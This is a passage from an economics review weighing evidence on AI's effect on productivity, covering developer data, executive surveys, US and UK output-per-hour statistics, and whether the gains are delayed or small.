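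Wider data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, are less reassuring. They cover 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that individual developers' gains had lasted until May 2026, but that review time, bugs per developer and failures per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. A team that spends its extra time fixing faults may finish no more than before.

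Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, downloads did not rise to match. Because 180% is the top of a range, the typical gap between the increases in coding and releases was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

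The lack of additional downloads suggests a bottleneck outside the software team. A company can train more reviewers or build a better release system, but it can't give users more time to try new programs. If the market for some kinds of software is already nearly full, part of the gap between coding and output will never close. Alternatively, the extra releases may have improved existing programs, which people could value without downloading anything new.

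Counts of pull requests can overstate output. Becker and colleagues point out that programmers using AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into several. An order to double output gives people another reason to split their work. Counts of releases are harder to inflate this way, so the 30% figure for releases is better evidence about output than the 180% figure for pull requests.

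### What executives report

The largest survey of AI's effect on firms covers all kinds of business, most of which do not sell software. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with three central banks and an Australian university to survey executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most of the respondents were chief executives, finance heads or other senior managers, and they were not paid to take part.

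About 69% of the firms used AI, a much larger share than in the US Census Bureau's survey. (Estimates of adoption differ more than tenfold between studies, probably because of differences in timing, wording and samples.) But 89% of executives reported that AI had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. They expected more from the next three years:

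| Expected effect of AI over three years | Average |
|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% |
| Productivity, US firms only | +2.25% |
| Output | +0.8% |
| Employment | −0.7% |

The expected gain in productivity is less than half a percentage point a year overall, and 0.75 points a year in the United States. The American figure is half of Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points. But the total American gain would be more than three times the 0.66% that Acemoglu forecast, in less than a third of the time. Acemoglu was forecasting total factor productivity, so the real difference may be smaller.

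Sales per employee can understate the benefits of AI. If AI lowers costs for every firm in an industry, competition may force them to cut prices, and their customers will gain while sales per employee stay the same. National statisticians try to correct for price changes, but an executive answering a survey may not.

A second survey had more hopeful results. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 748 executives in the United States, most of them heads of finance, in late 2025 and early 2026. On average, the executives believed that AI had raised their firms' labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected a 3.0% gain in 2026.

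The results of the two surveys are closer than they seem. The nine in ten is a share of firms, and the 1.8% is an average across firms, which can be positive even when most gain nothing. If 89 firms out of 100 see no change and the other 11 gain 10% each, the average gain is 1.1%. The samples also differ. American executives expected more from AI than those in the other three countries, and some respondents to the smaller survey were recruited through a finance association, Nasdaq and Duke University's alumni. More than half of the firms in that survey had invested in AI. Baslandze and colleagues consider the results broadly consistent on the few questions common to both surveys.

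Their other finding, which is harder to explain, is that executives believed in a productivity gain two to four times larger than their own revenue and staff figures implied. The researchers had also asked how much AI had changed each firm's revenue and number of employees, and calculated productivity from the answers. The calculated gain in 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

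Baslandze and colleagues think revenue probably lags behind real improvements, including improvements in quality. This is plausible, especially as the gains were linked most closely to new products and better service, which take time to bring in money, and less to cost savings. But METR's programmers also believed their gain was larger than the measured one, and delayed revenue could not explain that difference. Executives may therefore be overestimating what AI has done for them.

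The survey respondents' forecasts of sales and wages a year ahead have been close to what happened at their firms, which is the survey's one check on their judgement. Their estimates of AI's effect cannot be checked this way, because no executive can observe how much the firm would have sold without AI.

### The American productivity figures

In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve theory, argued in the *Financial Times* that productivity gains from AI had begun to appear. He estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost double the average annual rate of 1.4% over the previous decade. In his view, firms were finishing the costly period of reorganisation and starting to benefit from it.

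He was writing before the official figure for the whole year came out. It appeared in March and was lower. This table gives growth in output per hour in American business outside farming:

| Period | Growth |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019, average per year | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026, average per year | 2.2% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

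The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, and the rest from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which reports the official release of 5 November. By these figures, labour productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, although Americans used AI more in 2025. Growth slowed very slightly again over the following year, while AI use kept rising.

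The 3.6% in The Tribune's headline is the growth from one quarter to the next, converted to a yearly rate. Such figures are unstable. In June 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its first-quarter estimate from 0.8% to 0.3%, as Quartz (2026) reported. In November it raised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4% to 2.1%. The third-quarter estimate may rise too, because on 25 November the Commerce Department raised its estimate of growth in total output for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026).

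Some revisions have favored Brynjolfsson. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reduced its count of hours worked for every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the summer of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised productivity. This helped to lift average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Another revision could raise or lower the 2025 figure, and Brynjolfsson's 2.7% may turn out to be more accurate than it looks now.

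Timing is a bigger problem for his argument. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and finds that productivity growth averaged 2.7% a year from then until late 2025. ChatGPT was only a few weeks old when the acceleration began, and even in August 2024, Americans used generative AI in at most 3.5% of their working hours. Something else must have caused at least the first part of the acceleration.

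Output may have grown for several reasons other than the use of AI. Yotzov and colleagues note that Americans have been founding businesses at an unusually high rate since 2021. New firms often bring in new methods. Companies may also have given their workers more equipment. Building data centres for AI also adds to output, whether or not the firms that later rent them do anything useful with them.

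Britain offers a rough comparison. Output per hour there rose by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, faster than in the United States, although British workers had been using AI for about half as large a share of their hours as American workers. The British figure is uncertain because it comes from a new method. News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026) reports that switching to this method raised measured growth between 1997 and 2024 from 34.0% to 40.7% without any change in output, and the Office for National Statistics advises looking at longer trends. Still, if a country that uses AI less can have such a year, a similar year in America may not be due to AI.

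A few good years are also weak evidence of a lasting change. Suppose that growth varies at random around its average with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so that about two thirds of years fall within a point of the average. If the average then rises by $\Delta$ points, the number of years before the change stands out with roughly 95% confidence is about

$$n=\left(\frac{2}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

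An increase of 1.3 points, the figure Brynjolfsson claimed, would stand out after two or three years. An increase of about 0.7 points in total factor productivity, like that of the computer boom of the late 1990s, would take eight years, which helps explain why many economists still doubted the boom in 2000. An increase of half a point would take 16 years.

A reasonable guess is that AI is now adding half a percentage point to annual US productivity growth. The share of American working hours in which people use AI has been growing by about two percentage points a year. If people get 25% more done in those hours, productivity grows by an extra $0.02\times0.25=0.005$, or half a point, a year. This is close to what Baslandze and colleagues calculated from revenue, and it could be part of the 2.2% productivity growth recorded for 2025. Three or four years of national figures are not enough to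 confirm the estimate or rule it out.

Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that advises firms on where to use AI, and an upturn would support his theory. These interests are a reason to give more weight to what people without such a stake say about the cause of the growth, but not to doubt the arithmetic, which anyone can check against public data.

### A delay or a small effect

The nine in ten executives who reported no effect from AI could be at firms that will benefit after they reorganise or at firms that will never benefit much. Their answers therefore don't show whether the effect is delayed or small. The national figures don't show this either, because they would look much the same in both cases. The gap between what executives believe and what revenue implies could be income that has not yet arrived or wishful thinking.

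The best evidence for a delay comes from software. The ten programmers who took part in both METR experiments went from losing time with AI to apparently saving it within about a year. The delay came from tools that were not yet good enough and from people learning to use them. At the company studied by He and colleagues, work was visibly queuing for review, and managers were changing the process to shorten the queue. A gain held up at an identifiable stage is more likely to arrive eventually than one that nobody can locate.

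Other findings fit a small effect better. Executives who use AI themselves average only 1.5 hours a week. The executives are well placed to know their firms' plans, yet they expect AI to add only 1.4% to productivity over three years. If they are right, the effect over that period will be modest as well as late. The missing downloads suggest that some of the extra production has no extra customers, which reorganising the producers would not fix.

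A trial with a large gain, such as the one on web servers, is compatible with both views. It shows that AI can save a lot of time on a suitable task. One would still expect the effect on the economy to be small if few tasks are suitable, and delayed if many are suitable but firms have yet to rearrange their work around them.

Better evidence will come from following the same firms over time. The executives' forecast of a 3.0% gain in 2026 can be checked at the end of this year, and revenue and staff numbers would be a better test than the executives' own impressions. Baslandze and colleagues calculate that the gain implied by revenue and staff numbers should roughly double in 2026, to more than 2% in finance and other highly skilled services. The forecast of 1.4% over three years can be checked around the end of 2028. If AI use keeps rising until then and firms that have eased their bottlenecks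 still sell no more per employee than those that have not, a small effect will be the more likely explanation.
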